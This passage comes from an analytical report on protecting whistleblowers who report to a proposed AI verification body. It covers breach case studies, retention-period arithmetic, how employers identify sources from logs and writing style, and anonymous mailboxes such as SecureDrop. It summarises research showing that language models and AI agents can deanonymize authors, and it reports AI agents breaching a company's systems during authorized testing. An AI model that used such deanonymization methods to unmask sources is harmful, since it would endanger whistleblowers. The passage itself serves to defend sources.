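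The breach also closed channels for new tips. The Toronto program stopped taking tips on October 21, the day CBC published its findings, and sent people to the police, who could not offer anonymity. Programs or police forces elsewhere in Ontario, in Manitoba and in Saskatchewan announced similar pauses, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner opens investigation into Crime Stoppers data breach* (2026). The federal privacy commissioner is examining Navigate360's safeguards. British Columbia's regulator is also investigating the local Crime Stoppers society, according to OIPC's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC investigating Crime Stoppers* (2026), so a program that hires a vendor may still be held responsible for protecting tips. Toronto Crime Stoppers now says any future partner will have to delete information it does not need.

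### Misuse by people with access

The hackers also showed Straight Arrow News a screenshot of a confidential page for P3's customers about a feature called "Session Information Disclosure". The feature is off by default, but customers can choose to have P3 record information about a tipster's connection, including the IP address. P3 keeps the information for up to 90 days and can release it on formal request if someone seriously misuses the system, for instance by threatening a person's life.

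There is a reasonable case for being able to trace tipsters, because a false report of an imminent shooting can send armed police to a school, and a tip line that can't trace hoaxes might attract more of them. In 2023 the Newfoundland and Labrador branch of the RCMP, Canada's federal police, warned in *Crime Stoppers Tipsters take warning in reporting fake tips* that "anonymity can be revoked" for serious false reports. But police can revoke anonymity only if somebody has kept data that leads to the tipster, and the same data could help someone with a worse motive. Straight Arrow News gave the example of an officer accused of misconduct who asks for the accuser's IP address, and could not establish what would stop the officer from getting it. It did not report that this had happened.

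People in authority sometimes try to identify anonymous critics. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of the British bank Barclays, asked the bank's security team to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about a recently hired senior employee. The team failed, and British regulators fined Staley in 2018 for the attempt.

The verification body could guard against insiders by requiring two officers to approve any search for a source's identity and by keeping a log that neither of them can edit. These controls would probably deter a curious analyst, but they are much weaker against a director who can order both officers to approve the search, or replace them. At Barclays, the most powerful executive in the company wanted the whistleblower's name, but the bank did not have it.

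### Disclosure to a government

Organizations can also disclose names deliberately, as part of their routine work. The best-known dispute over this concerns the UN human rights office in Geneva, whose servers were hacked in 2019.

Emma Reilly, a lawyer at the UN human rights office, objected in 2013 to its practice of telling Chinese diplomats whether particular activists were due to attend sessions of the UN Human Rights Council. The activists included Uyghurs and Tibetans living abroad, and Reilly said the practice endangered them and their relatives in China. In a 2017 statement, the office denied having endangered anyone. It said it confirmed names only after accreditation had formally begun, and only when it was sure there was no obvious security risk. The office later said it had ended the practice in 2015, but Reilly maintains that it continued.

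Reilly and the UN agree that the office confirmed some activists' names to China, but they disagree about how long this went on and whether it harmed anyone. The UN dismissed Reilly in 2021 over unauthorized communications with outsiders, including journalists. She brought several cases before the UN's internal tribunals. Those tribunals hear employment disputes, so their rulings concern how the UN treated her as a staff member and are a poor guide to what happened to the activists.

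The activists had registered to attend largely public meetings, where China could have seen many of them, so they were not confidential sources. Advance notice still helps a government that wants to pressure someone's family before that person travels. More important for an AI verification body, staff gave a member state information about its critics because they considered the request normal.

Firewalls and encryption would not have helped, because the office was using its own data as it intended. A strict rule against confirming names could have prevented the disclosures if senior officials were willing to refuse a powerful member. A verification body under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could not easily refuse the United States or China, but it could avoid having whistleblowers' names. The UN does not have that option because it needs to know who is entering its building.

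### Mistakes

In 2012 The Wall Street Journal reported that a lawyer at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose reward program is a model for some of the AI proposals, had exposed a source by mistake. While questioning an executive of Pipeline Trading Systems, a trading firm under investigation, the lawyer showed him a notebook. The executive recognized the handwriting of a former employee, who had given the notebook to the SEC in confidence.

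The lawyer exposed the man by using evidence the man had supplied, so restricting access to his name would not have protected him. A regulator that had never learned his name could have made the same mistake. Using a typed extract might have avoided this, if its content did not also point to him. Ines's spreadsheet carries a similar risk, because an inspector who shows it to the data center's managers also reveals the user name of its last editor.

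The other kind of mistake is technical. In 2020 Italy's data protection authority fined Sapienza University of Rome €30,000 after the identities of two people who had reported suspected misconduct became accessible online. A software update had reset the access permissions on the university's reporting system, so outsiders could open pages meant only for staff handling the reports.

The university could have prevented this exposure by encrypting the names or checking the permissions after the update. It could also have removed the risk by deleting the names once it no longer needed them, without relying on anyone to remember to check the settings after each later update.

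## How retention time changes the number of people exposed

Sapienza exposed two people, but a verification body that receives reports every year could expose far more. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many of them early deletion would protect. The inputs are illustrative because nobody knows how many people would report to such a body.

### The people one breach would expose

Let L be the number of people who report under their own names each year, R the retention period (the number of years the body keeps each name before deleting it), and D the dwell time in years.

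If L people report each year and the body keeps each name for R years, the files contain L × R names on the day an intruder gets in. The intruder copies them all. If he has access for D years, he also copies the names of the L × D people who report during that time. One breach therefore exposes about L(R + D) people. Deleting names during the intrusion doesn't reduce this number, because the intruder already has copies.

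Suppose 100 people a year report by name and an intruder stays in the body's network for four months, about as long as the hackers who entered the UN's network in 2021. If the body keeps names for 15 years, the intruder can take the 1,500 already on file and about 33 more that arrive during the four months, or about 1,533 in total. If it keeps names for three months, the total is about 58, because only 25 are on file at the start. If the body never collects names, it has none to steal, though the reports themselves might still identify some people.

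The table repeats the calculation for shorter intrusions. The three dwell times span the range in the earlier cases where the length is known.

| Retention period | Intruder stays 6 days | Intruder stays 70 days | Intruder stays 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1,502 | 1,519 | 1,533 |
| 1 year | 102 | 119 | 133 |
| 3 months | 27 | 44 | 58 |
| Deleted the same day | 2 | 19 | 33 |
| Never collected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

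Cutting the retention period from 15 years to three months reduces the number of people exposed from 1,533 to 58, or by 96 percent. But more than half of those 58 reported after the intruder got in, and deleting names sooner would not help them. Suppose Ines, the data-center engineer, types her name into the web form in the second month of the intrusion. The intruder can copy it that evening, so even deleting it at midnight would not protect her. The body could have protected her only by catching the intruder sooner or by not asking for her name.

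Catching intruders quickly helps much more if the body deletes names early. Removing an intruder after six days instead of four months would cut the number of people exposed by about half if names are kept for three months, but by only 2 percent if they are kept for 15 years.

Early deletion also makes it harder to warn people. If the body kept names for three months and discovered an intruder after four, it would already have deleted 33 of the 58 names he had copied. It could not look up those 33 sources, so it could only publish the dates of the intrusion and hope they saw the notice.

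The formula describes nearly the worst case, in which the intruder reaches the names on his first day and keeps his access until somebody removes him. If he found the file only on his last day, he would get the L × R names on it at that time and miss the ones the body had already deleted. The formula also applies only once the body has been running for at least R years. A body with a 15-year rule would expose about 333 people in a breach at the end of its third year. The founders could therefore adopt a long retention period and see little of the added exposure while they were still in charge.

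The assumption of 100 reports a year doesn't affect how the retention rules compare. A body that received 1,000 reports a year would expose ten times as many people under every rule, so 15-year retention would still expose about 26 times as many as three-month retention.

### The European Central Bank's two periods

The periods of 15 years and three months come from the privacy statement for the European Central Bank's whistleblowing platform, which takes reports of suspected breaches by banks and by the authorities that supervise them. The ECB keeps personal data for 15 years if a report is relevant to its tasks under the Single Supervisory Mechanism, the EU's system of banking supervision. It keeps the data for three months if the report is relevant only to the ECB's other tasks or not relevant at all.

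Both periods start when the case file closes, so the ECB also holds a name for as long as the case is open. If an AI verification body copied these rules and its cases stayed open for two years on average, the retention periods in the formula would be 17 years and two and a quarter years. A four-month breach would then expose about 1,733 people under the longer rule and 258 under the shorter one. The extra two years add 200 people under either rule, which more than quadruples the total under the shorter one. A body that promises to delete names three months after closing a case should probably also limit how long a case can stay open.

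The ECB keeps data from relevant reports longest, and these reports probably come from people who knew something damaging. Suppose the verification body used the ECB's retention periods and 20 of its 100 yearly reports were relevant. Ignoring the time that cases stay open, a four-month breach would expose about 353 people, 307 of whom would have sent relevant reports. Quickly deleting the names attached to irrelevant reports is easy, but it does little to protect the sources in most danger.

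The ECB's statement does not explain the choice of 15 years. Enforcement cases and appeals can last a long time, and a supervisor might need a witness again. A verification body might also need a witness again if a government disputed a finding, but that would justify keeping the names in disputed cases, not every name from the past 15 years.

The ECB may have fewer names than the formula predicts, because its web platform accepts anonymous reports. The ECB also deletes the data on the platform, which an outside company runs, once staff have moved the report into the bank's own records system.

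### Copies that outlive deletion

The retention period in the formula should be that of the longest-lived copy. Suppose the body deletes a name from its case system after three months but keeps each nightly backup for a year. The last backup made before the deletion still contains the name, so it remains recoverable for 15 months after the body receives it. An intruder who could read the backups would get about 158 names in a four-month breach, nearly three times the number calculated from the three-month deletion rule.

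The body could keep backups for a shorter time, but it would be less able to recover if an attacker destroyed or quietly altered its files. It could leave the names out of the backups, but it might lose contact with some sources if a disk failed. It could also encrypt each name with a separate key and destroy that key on the deletion date, which would make the old copies unreadable unless someone had backed up the key too.

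If the case system fails and staff restore last month's backup, every name they have deleted since then comes back. Staff would have to keep a list of deletions and repeat them after each restoration. That list should use case numbers, because a list of deleted names would itself identify sources.

Logs are harder to delete quickly, because the body has good reasons to keep them. A record of who opened which file can expose an analyst who reads files out of curiosity, and investigators need network logs to work out what an intruder took. Those logs are of little use unless they cover the whole intrusion. If the body deleted them after 30 days, it would have no record of the first three months of a four-month intrusion. But a web server's log may contain a whistleblower's IP address, and an access log may reveal her name by showing that an officer opened a file called "Ines, interview notes".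 The body could keep access logs for a long time fairly safely if they identified files only by case number, and it could set the web server not to record IP addresses.

The ECB's privacy statement sets no separate period for backups or logs. Some of P3's stolen records were nearly 40 years old, which shows that a theft can expose decades of data when old records accumulate.

Some copies of a source's personal data may be outside the body's control. When the ECB passes a report to a national authority, it leaves out these data unless the source has consented or a court has ordered the disclosure. A source can consent in advance, on the condition that the authority gives good reasons for needing the data. Once the authority has the data, it may still hold a copy after the ECB deletes its own on time. Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, the body would have this problem in every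 case.

### The chance of a breach while a name is on file

A longer retention period also raises the chance that any given person's name leaks. Suppose the body has a 10 percent chance of a breach each year. Its chance of going 15 years without a breach is 0.9 to the 15th power, or about 21 percent, so the chance of at least one breach is about 79 percent.

An intruder may already be inside when a source reports, so Ines is exposed if one arrives at any time from four months before her report until the body deletes her name. The chance of this is about 80 percent with a 15-year rule, about 6 percent with a three-month rule, and still about 3.5 percent if the body deletes her name the same day.

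These figures depend on the assumed 10 percent. The ten incidents described earlier could support a yearly rate of 8 percent or 0.2 percent, depending on which organizations one counts. The chance of at least one breach in 15 years would be about 71 percent at the higher rate and 3 percent at the lower one.

CERT-EU's work for the EU's institutions offers a rough check. In 2025 it responded to nine significant incidents. The EU has several dozen institutions and agencies, so a yearly rate of around 10 percent is plausible for organizations of this kind. But one institution could have had more than one of the incidents, and a significant incident need not expose anyone's name. A well-isolated file of sources might survive a breach that reached the body's email, so 10 percent could be too high for the file. It could also be too low, because few EU agencies hold anything a foreign intelligence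 service would want as badly. Even so, espionage, together with gaining footholds for later use, was the leading motive behind the activity CERT-EU tracked, at 38 percent.

The formula also treats the yearly chance of a breach as constant. That chance might fall if the body improves its security after a first breach, or rise if the intruder sells the access to somebody else.

### What exposure could cost a source

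A count of exposed people weights them all equally, though some might suffer no harm and others a great deal. The 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied give some idea of the harm. Between 57 and 67 percent involved retaliation, and between 13 and 23 percent involved death threats. The lower figures count only the clear cases, and the higher ones also include every unclear case.

Between 27 and 37 percent of the sample faced harassment, and 20 to 30 percent were unjustly dismissed. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent, though it helped those of 17 to 30 percent. Three of the four people known to have received death threats worked for private companies, including a bank and an aircraft engine maker, so people who accuse governments are not the only ones in danger.

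If the retaliation rate applied to everyone in a stolen file, about 870 to 1,020 people would suffer retaliation after a breach under the 15-year rule, and 33 to 39 under the three-month rule. These figures are not a forecast, because a thief might never pass the names to an employer and the sample has several biases.

Retaliation may have helped make some of these people famous enough for the lists from which Beri and Baker randomly drew their cases, so the rate among ordinary sources could be lower. The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it is weak evidence about people who were ignored. About 73 percent of the cases occurred in the United States, probably because one of the lists came from an organization in Washington. A source inside a state project elsewhere could face prison or worse, and American cases would not reflect that risk. The sample is also small. Even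 without these biases, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate between about 39 and 73 percent.

The sample is even less informative about people who tried to stay anonymous. The four who are known to have sought anonymity all had it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Beri and Baker do not count Thomas Tamm, a source for The New York Times whose name also came out, because he had told the reporters that they did not have to go to jail for him. Four people are far too few to estimate a rate, and neither Manning nor Winner was exposed by the theft of a list, but their cases suggest that a source who avoids giving a name can still be in danger.

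Leaking an older name may also do less harm. An engineer who reported 14 years ago may have changed jobs or retired, and her old employer may no longer exist. If the danger to a source halved every five years, the 15-year rule would do roughly eleven times as much harm as the three-month rule, rather than 26 times. But the danger may not fade so quickly for sources in state projects, because a government can prosecute someone years later or go after relatives who never left the country.

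### Whether past breach rates will hold

Past breaches may be a poor guide to future ones because AI has made it easier to find and exploit software flaws. Seven of the nine incidents that CERT-EU handled in 2025 began with attackers exploiting such a flaw, and in two of those seven, the flaw had no fix yet.

Defenders are finding many more security flaws than they can repair. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AI to search for flaws through a project called Glasswing. After seven months it had reported thousands, but software makers had fixed only 217, according to an analysis by the security researcher Patrick Garrity that Poireault (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Attackers may not know about the unfixed flaws, but one with a similar model might find them. In November 2026 Anthropic shortened the period before it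 discloses a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) presents this change as a response to AI-enabled discovery. A small organization that took two months to install updates would still be vulnerable when the flaw was disclosed.

Attackers also already use AI to break into computer systems. Anthropic has described an espionage campaign against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human involvement.

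In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a program in which Anthropic lets outside researchers test its security. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the weak points were in ordinary tools for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral's draft report describes access to salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

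Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed how serious it was. It said the agents had reached a limited set of systems, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights (the trained parameters of its models). Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it had shut off the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

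The companies also describe the speed of the attack differently. Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both accounts could be right if Cathedral's 12 hours cover only the successful attempt. Even several days is short compared with the months for which a verification body might keep a name.

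The direct attempts failed, which suggests that good security still works against AI agents. The business tools did not hold up as well, and a verification body would probably keep its payment records and visit logs in tools like these. One successful test against one company is not enough to estimate a new yearly breach rate, and defenders can use AI to find their own weaknesses first. But if AI doubled the assumed yearly chance of a breach to 20 percent, the chance of Ines's name leaking would rise from 6 to about 12 percent under the three-month rule, and from 80 to 97 percent under the 15-year rule.

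Faster attacks would also make quick detection less useful. If agents needed only 12 hours to get in and copy everything, and the body shut them out the same day, hardly anyone would report during the breach. But the agents would still have about 1,500 names under the 15-year rule and 25 under the three-month rule.

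## How a source can be identified when no name is stored

If a verification body never collects names, an intruder can't steal them but can still steal the reports. A report may contain enough clues for a determined employer to identify its author, so collecting less data gives sources only limited protection.

### How an employer narrows the list of suspects

Suppose an AI lab with 300 staff is secretly carrying out a training run that the agreement forbids. Somebody sends the verification body an unsigned report about it that quotes a paragraph from an internal planning document. The report later leaks, and the lab's managers read it.

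At first the anonymity set is the whole staff. The managers check who belonged to the project's chat channel or attended its meetings and find that 40 people knew about the run. The access log shows that 12 of them opened the planning document. The quoted paragraph was in the document for only one afternoon before somebody rewrote it, so the source probably copied it then. Badge records show that three of the 12 were at work that afternoon.

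| Record the managers check | People left | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Staff list | 300 | 0.3% |
| Chat channel and meeting invitations | 40 | 2.5% |
| Document access log | 12 | 8% |
| Badge records | 3 | 33% |

The lab owns all these records, and the body cannot delete them. The body can only limit the details in its own files that the managers could look up. If the report had described the training run without quoting the document, the managers would have been left with 40 suspects.

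Access logs can also implicate the wrong people. A source who photographed a colleague's screen would not appear in the log, and all three suspects would be innocent. The lab might fire them anyway, so a small anonymity set also endangers the source's colleagues.

### The search for Reality Winner

In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, mailed a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election to The Intercept, a news outlet. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, by the FBI agent Garrick (2017), describes how investigators found her.

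On May 30 the outlet contacted the agency about an upcoming story and gave it a copy of the document. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. An audit found that six people had printed it. The agency examined their desk computers, and only Winner's showed email contact with the outlet. She admitted the leak to the FBI on June 3, and later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than five years.

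The emails that singled her out were a request for a podcast transcript and a confirmation that appeared to be automatic, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*. Because the emails were unrelated to the leak, an innocent podcast listener among the six would have looked just as suspicious.

The printed pages may have contained another clue. Many color laser printers add nearly invisible yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the date and time. Bitdefender reports that the security consultant Robert Graham decoded such dots in the published document. Garrick's affidavit does not mention them, and the agency may not have needed them, since it already had the print records.

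The outlet prompted the search by showing the agency the document itself. A verification body's inspectors could make the same mistake by handing a lab's managers a leaked file and asking them to explain it. If the outlet had shared only a typed copy, the agency would not have seen the creases or dots, though it could still have checked who had opened the report.

### What newer workplace records can reveal

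Printer records can now contain much more than file names. In January 2026, US prosecutors charged Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, an IT specialist working for a government contractor, with unlawfully keeping national defense information. They allege that he pasted screenshots of a classified report into a Word file with an innocuous name and printed it. Mazurov reported in The Intercept (2026) that this would have kept the report's title out of the print log, but his employer could retrieve copies of the printed pages.

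Another case also involved web records. That October, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor accused of leaking CIA reports to a journalist who publishes a newsletter. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), investigators found that no more than six people had opened the newsletter's page from the government facility where he worked. He was the only person they identified who had opened all five classified reports and all five articles. These are allegations, and his public defender declined to comment, according to Trotta's *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026).

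A source who sends several documents is easier to find. In the invented lab, 12 of the 40 people who knew about the run had opened the planning document. If the source also quoted a second document with 12 readers, and the two groups overlapped only by chance, about four people on average would have opened both. A third such document would reduce the average to about two, including the source. Teammates tend to read the same files, so in a real case the group of possible sources would probably shrink more slowly. Still, when an analyst asks for "anything else you have," each additional file the source sends increases the risk of being identified.

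Timing can connect a source directly to the body. If the lab's network log shows that one employee opened the body's reporting page an hour before a report arrived, managers could probably identify the source without the document log. The body could advise people to use a personal device away from work. It could also record only the month each report arrived, so that someone who stole its records could not match exact times to the lab's network log, but its analysts would then find it harder to reconstruct the order of events.

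### Writing style

A source's writing style can identify her even if she attaches no documents. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, compares an unsigned text with samples by known authors. *Protecting Anonymous Speech* (2021) cites a 2012 experiment in which this method picked the right author out of 100,000 people 20 percent of the time. An employer would have far fewer people to consider, and it would have plenty of samples because its computers store much of what its staff write, as Wang (2023) pointed out in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*.

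Some language models can now recognize authors without being given samples of their writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference that never published the reviews or their authors' names. The researchers gave each model one review at a time, with no internet access or list of candidates, and asked who had written it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55 percent of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000, its accuracy rose to 76 percent when the researchers supplied a list of 3,672 reviewers. The best possible score was 84 percent, because some reviewers were not on the list.

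This method works only for writers the model already has some information about. Fable 5.2 recognized 76 percent of the reviews by people whose names it rated as very familiar, but none of those by people whose names it rated as unfamiliar. Many researchers at AI labs have published papers, so they would be fairly exposed. A data-center engineer like Ines who has published nothing would be much safer from this method, but her employer could still identify her by comparing the report with her emails.

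Short texts are also harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14 percent of stories under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000, although each group had only about 30 stories. A source could therefore gain some protection by sending a few plain sentences instead of a long memo.

The content of a text can be as revealing as its style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents summaries of posts by 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and links removed. The agents searched the web and correctly identified 67 percent of the users, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. When they named somebody, they were right 90 percent of the time. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to hide.

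The same team also tested the agents on partly redacted interviews with scientists about their work. These interviews are more like a whistleblower's report. The agents appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists and got two others wrong. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the true number is uncertain.

A large pool of candidates gives only limited protection. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. With 1,000 accounts to choose from, their system found 68 percent of the matches, and nine in ten of its answers were right. With 89,000 accounts, it still found 55 percent.

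An employer that has already checked its logs would have far fewer people to choose from. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether two older open models could pick a paper's author from five candidates who worked on closely related topics. Given only the title and abstract, the models were right 40 to 42 percent of the time, about twice as often as chance. Newer models would probably do better.

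None of these experiments used whistleblower reports or an employer's email archive, so they don't show how likely a source like Ines is to be identified. They do suggest that a model could help managers choose among the 12 people who opened a document, but it could also mislead them. On recently published texts, 13 percent of the answers that Fable 5.2 gave with at least 25 percent confidence named the wrong person.

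### Cleaning reports on receipt

Removing metadata is the easiest way to protect a source. Staff can copy a spreadsheet's values into a new file, which leaves out the name of the last editor. But this also discards the editing history, which can help show whether the file is genuine.

A document's wording may also identify its source. In a canary trap, an employer gives each suspect a slightly different version of a document and waits to see which version leaks. Retyping the document would remove any yellow printer dots but keep the distinctive wording, so the body's staff would have to paraphrase it.

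Software that searches for names and addresses can also leave a source identifiable. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, found that a commercial tool for removing personal information failed to protect 74 percent of the information in a medical dataset. Such a tool would probably delete the three colleagues' names from Ines's memo but leave the date and subject of their conversation, which the colleagues would recognize.

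Paraphrasing removes more clues. Desai and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. On 398 confidential peer reviews by six people, two models' accuracy at identifying the reviewer fell from about 41 percent to 15 percent. The rewriting had much less effect on papers and stories. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two models, identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and 27 or 28 after the rewriting. The researchers did not test their strongest model, Fable 5.2, on the rewritten texts, so the protection may be weaker than these figures suggest.

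Paraphrasing therefore seems to do little for well-known writers, and it can also damage the report. In one example from *I Am No One* (2026), a rewriting method hid a blogger's identity by collapsing a post on several subjects into a single sentence. Another method shortened the post about as much but failed to hide the author.

Rewriting a memo to hide its source could remove details the verification body needs. Inspectors need to know which hall to visit, but not that Ines heard about the training run from three colleagues. Analysts could keep what she reported and cut how she learned it. That would make her report harder to assess, and it would not protect her identity if only three people knew which hall was involved. The body should also run any rewriting model on its own computers, since sending the memo to an outside company would create another copy.

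As the Toronto tips showed, cleaning a report doesn't protect the source from a thief who finds the original, but deleting the original destroys evidence. The body could wait to delete it until inspectors had confirmed the violation, because it could then rely on their findings. But the original could be stolen in the weeks before confirmation, and in a disputed case the body might want to keep it for years.

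### Delaying action and inspecting several sites

Even if nobody steals the report, an inspection can expose its source, for instance if inspectors go straight to a hall that only one team can enter.

Waiting can increase the number of possible sources. Suppose 12 people have read the planning document when the report arrives, and 30 have read it a month later. If the body waits that month and reveals nothing that dates the leak, the managers have 30 suspects. But if they learn that the source saw the paragraph that was in the document for only one afternoon, the delay adds no suspects. The forbidden training run also continues during the delay, and a two-month run could be half over before inspectors arrive.

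The body could instead inspect five sites at once, so that no operator knows which site prompted the visits. This hides the source well until inspectors find a violation at one site, because its operator will then assume that the report came from there. The random inspections that Richter and Kusner propose would leave more doubt. If half of the inspections that uncovered violations had begun at random, an operator found in violation would know there was an even chance that no informant existed.

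If the body visited five sites for each report instead of one, four reports would use up the draft treaty's yearly limit of 20 challenge inspections in one country. Four of the five sites would also not qualify for inspection, because the body would have no credible information about them. Their operators might start looking for informants and punish employees who had reported nothing.

### What stolen names add to stolen reports

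The more a report already narrows the search for its source, the less a thief gains from a stolen name. Suppose a thief took the 1,533 reports from the earlier 15-year example, found no names with them, and guessed each source at random from that report's anonymity set.

| People who could have sent each report | Sources guessed correctly without names | Sources identified with names |
|---|---|---|
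| 3 | 511 | 1,533 |
| 40 | 38 | 1,533 |
| 300 | 5 | 1,533 |

Leaving out names protects nearly every source when 40 or 300 people could have made the report. When only three could have, guessing would still expose a third of the sources, and an employer willing to punish all three suspects would always punish the source, even with no name stored.

Even when stolen records narrow the source to three engineers, a name would still be useful to a company that has to justify a dismissal in court or a prosecutor who has to prove a charge, because they need more than a one-in-three guess. A government that can detain all three without explanation wouldn't need the name.

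Whether a thief can identify a source also depends on what other records the thief has. A criminal gang could use a list of names immediately, but it could not narrow 300 employees down to three without the lab's logs. The lab has those logs, and a government running its own AI project might have them too. If the gang published the stolen reports, the lab could check them against its logs and narrow the list itself.

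Deleting names after three months would therefore do little to protect sources with small anonymity sets if the body kept their original reports for 15 years. The body needs to delete those reports after three months too, even though it would lose evidence.

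## Contacting a source again without knowing the name

A verification body could probably ask follow-up questions without knowing a source's name. The body needs somewhere to leave a message, and the source needs a way to show that she sent the original report. Anonymous mailboxes, which newsrooms and regulators already use, provide both. But the source has to come back to check the mailbox, and it won't protect her if someone is monitoring the computer she uses.

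### How an anonymous mailbox works

SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks are free programs for running such a mailbox. SecureDrop is mainly for newsrooms, while GlobaLeaks has a wider range of users, including companies and public agencies. More than 30,000 organizations were using GlobaLeaks by 2023, according to its developers and Transparency International in *How to set-up an initiative to provide online whistleblowing platforms* (Ferro, Pellerano and colleagues, 2023).

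Suppose Ines, the data-center engineer, reports through SecureDrop. She opens the body's page on her own computer in Tor Browser, which relays her connection through several other computers so that the body's server never receives her IP address. The page gives her a codename to remember. She types her memo and attaches the spreadsheet, and the server encrypts both after she submits them.

The key that decrypts the files is on a separate laptop that never connects to the internet. An analyst carries the files to it, reads the memo and realizes that the memo doesn't identify the hall. He writes a question, and the server stores it in encrypted form.

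A week later Ines returns and enters her codename, which unlocks the question. She answers the question and then deletes it. The analyst can be fairly sure that the same person sent both messages, but he has no name, email address or phone number for her.

GlobaLeaks does much the same with a random 16-digit number, which the source receives after submitting a report. The number looks like a phone number, which makes it easier to hide, according to GlobaLeaks' *Application security*. There are 10 quadrillion possible numbers, so nobody is likely to guess one. A source can also use the mailbox to give her name once she has seen how the staff handle her report.

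### What a thief would find on the server

SecureDrop's *Threat Model* lists what an attacker could get from each part of the system. It covers an early version of the software, so some details may have changed. The table compares a thief who copies the server's disks with an intruder who controls the server while sources are using it.

| Data | Thief who copies the disks | Intruder on the running server |
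|---|---|---|
| Name | None, unless the report contains it | None, unless the report contains it |
| IP address | None, because Tor hides it | None, because Tor hides it |
| Codename | Only a hash | Readable when the source logs in |
| Reports | Encrypted | Readable as they arrive |
| Questions from analysts | Encrypted | Readable once the source logs in |

A hash is a scrambled version of the codename. The server can check it against what a source types, but nobody can feasibly turn it back into the codename.

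The intruder on the running server is more dangerous, though he still learns much less than he would from a list of names. At 100 reports a year, he could read about 33 new reports in four months. If the server also held 1,500 reports from the previous 15 years, he could copy them but not decrypt them without the key on the offline laptop. Encryption would protect old reports about as well as deletion would, as long as that key stayed secret.

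This protection ends when an analyst copies a decrypted report into an ordinary case-management system. GlobaLeaks lists data stored outside the platform among its remaining threats, along with poor retention policies and metadata in files. The verification body would have to protect the analysts' copies as carefully as the originals.

GlobaLeaks normally prevents system administrators from reading reports. An optional feature gives them spare keys, but GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol* warns that anyone with those keys could open other users' accounts. A body worried about intruders with administrators' passwords, like those who entered the UN's network in 2019, should probably leave this feature off. Users can recover their own keys separately, so an officer who forgot a password would not necessarily lose the reports.

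The software can have flaws. In February 2026, two security experts reviewed the program that journalists use to read SecureDrop submissions and found one medium-severity flaw and three low-severity ones, according to X41 D-Sec's *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application*. The worst would have let an attacker read, change or delete data, but only after taking over the component that connects the program to the server.

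The Intercept once replaced its SecureDrop server after learning of a flaw, although it thought a break-in was highly unlikely and said the flaw could not have revealed sources' IP addresses. It moved the old accounts to new hardware, but the server's web address changed, so it published a notice with the new one. A verification body that didn't know its sources' names would also have to rely on a public notice.

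### Lost and stolen codes

If Ines forgets her codename, the body cannot look it up, because the server stores only its hash. The body could not safely give her the codename anyway, since it has no way to check who is asking.

The source would have to open a new mailbox and explain that she had written before. The analyst could ask her about a detail from their earlier exchange, but an intruder who had read that exchange could answer too. The analyst would be safest treating her as a new source and checking her claims again. If she doesn't come back, the analyst won't get an answer to the question.

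A stolen codename can do more harm. Its holder can read any replies that Ines has not deleted and send messages as her. A manager at the data center who found the codename on paper in Ines's desk could tell the analyst that the training run was in a different hall, and the inspectors might go to the wrong one. SecureDrop advises sources to memorize the codename and destroy any written copy. Having a codename shows that Ines visited the site but not necessarily that she submitted anything, so she has some room for denial.

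### The EU AI Office's two tools

The closest working example of such a channel for AI is the whistleblower tool of the EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI law. The European Commission, to which the Office belongs, says whistleblowers can follow the progress of a report and answer questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous. The tool opened on November 24, 2025. It was the first official channel anywhere specifically for AI whistleblowers, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can attach documents and write in any official EU language.

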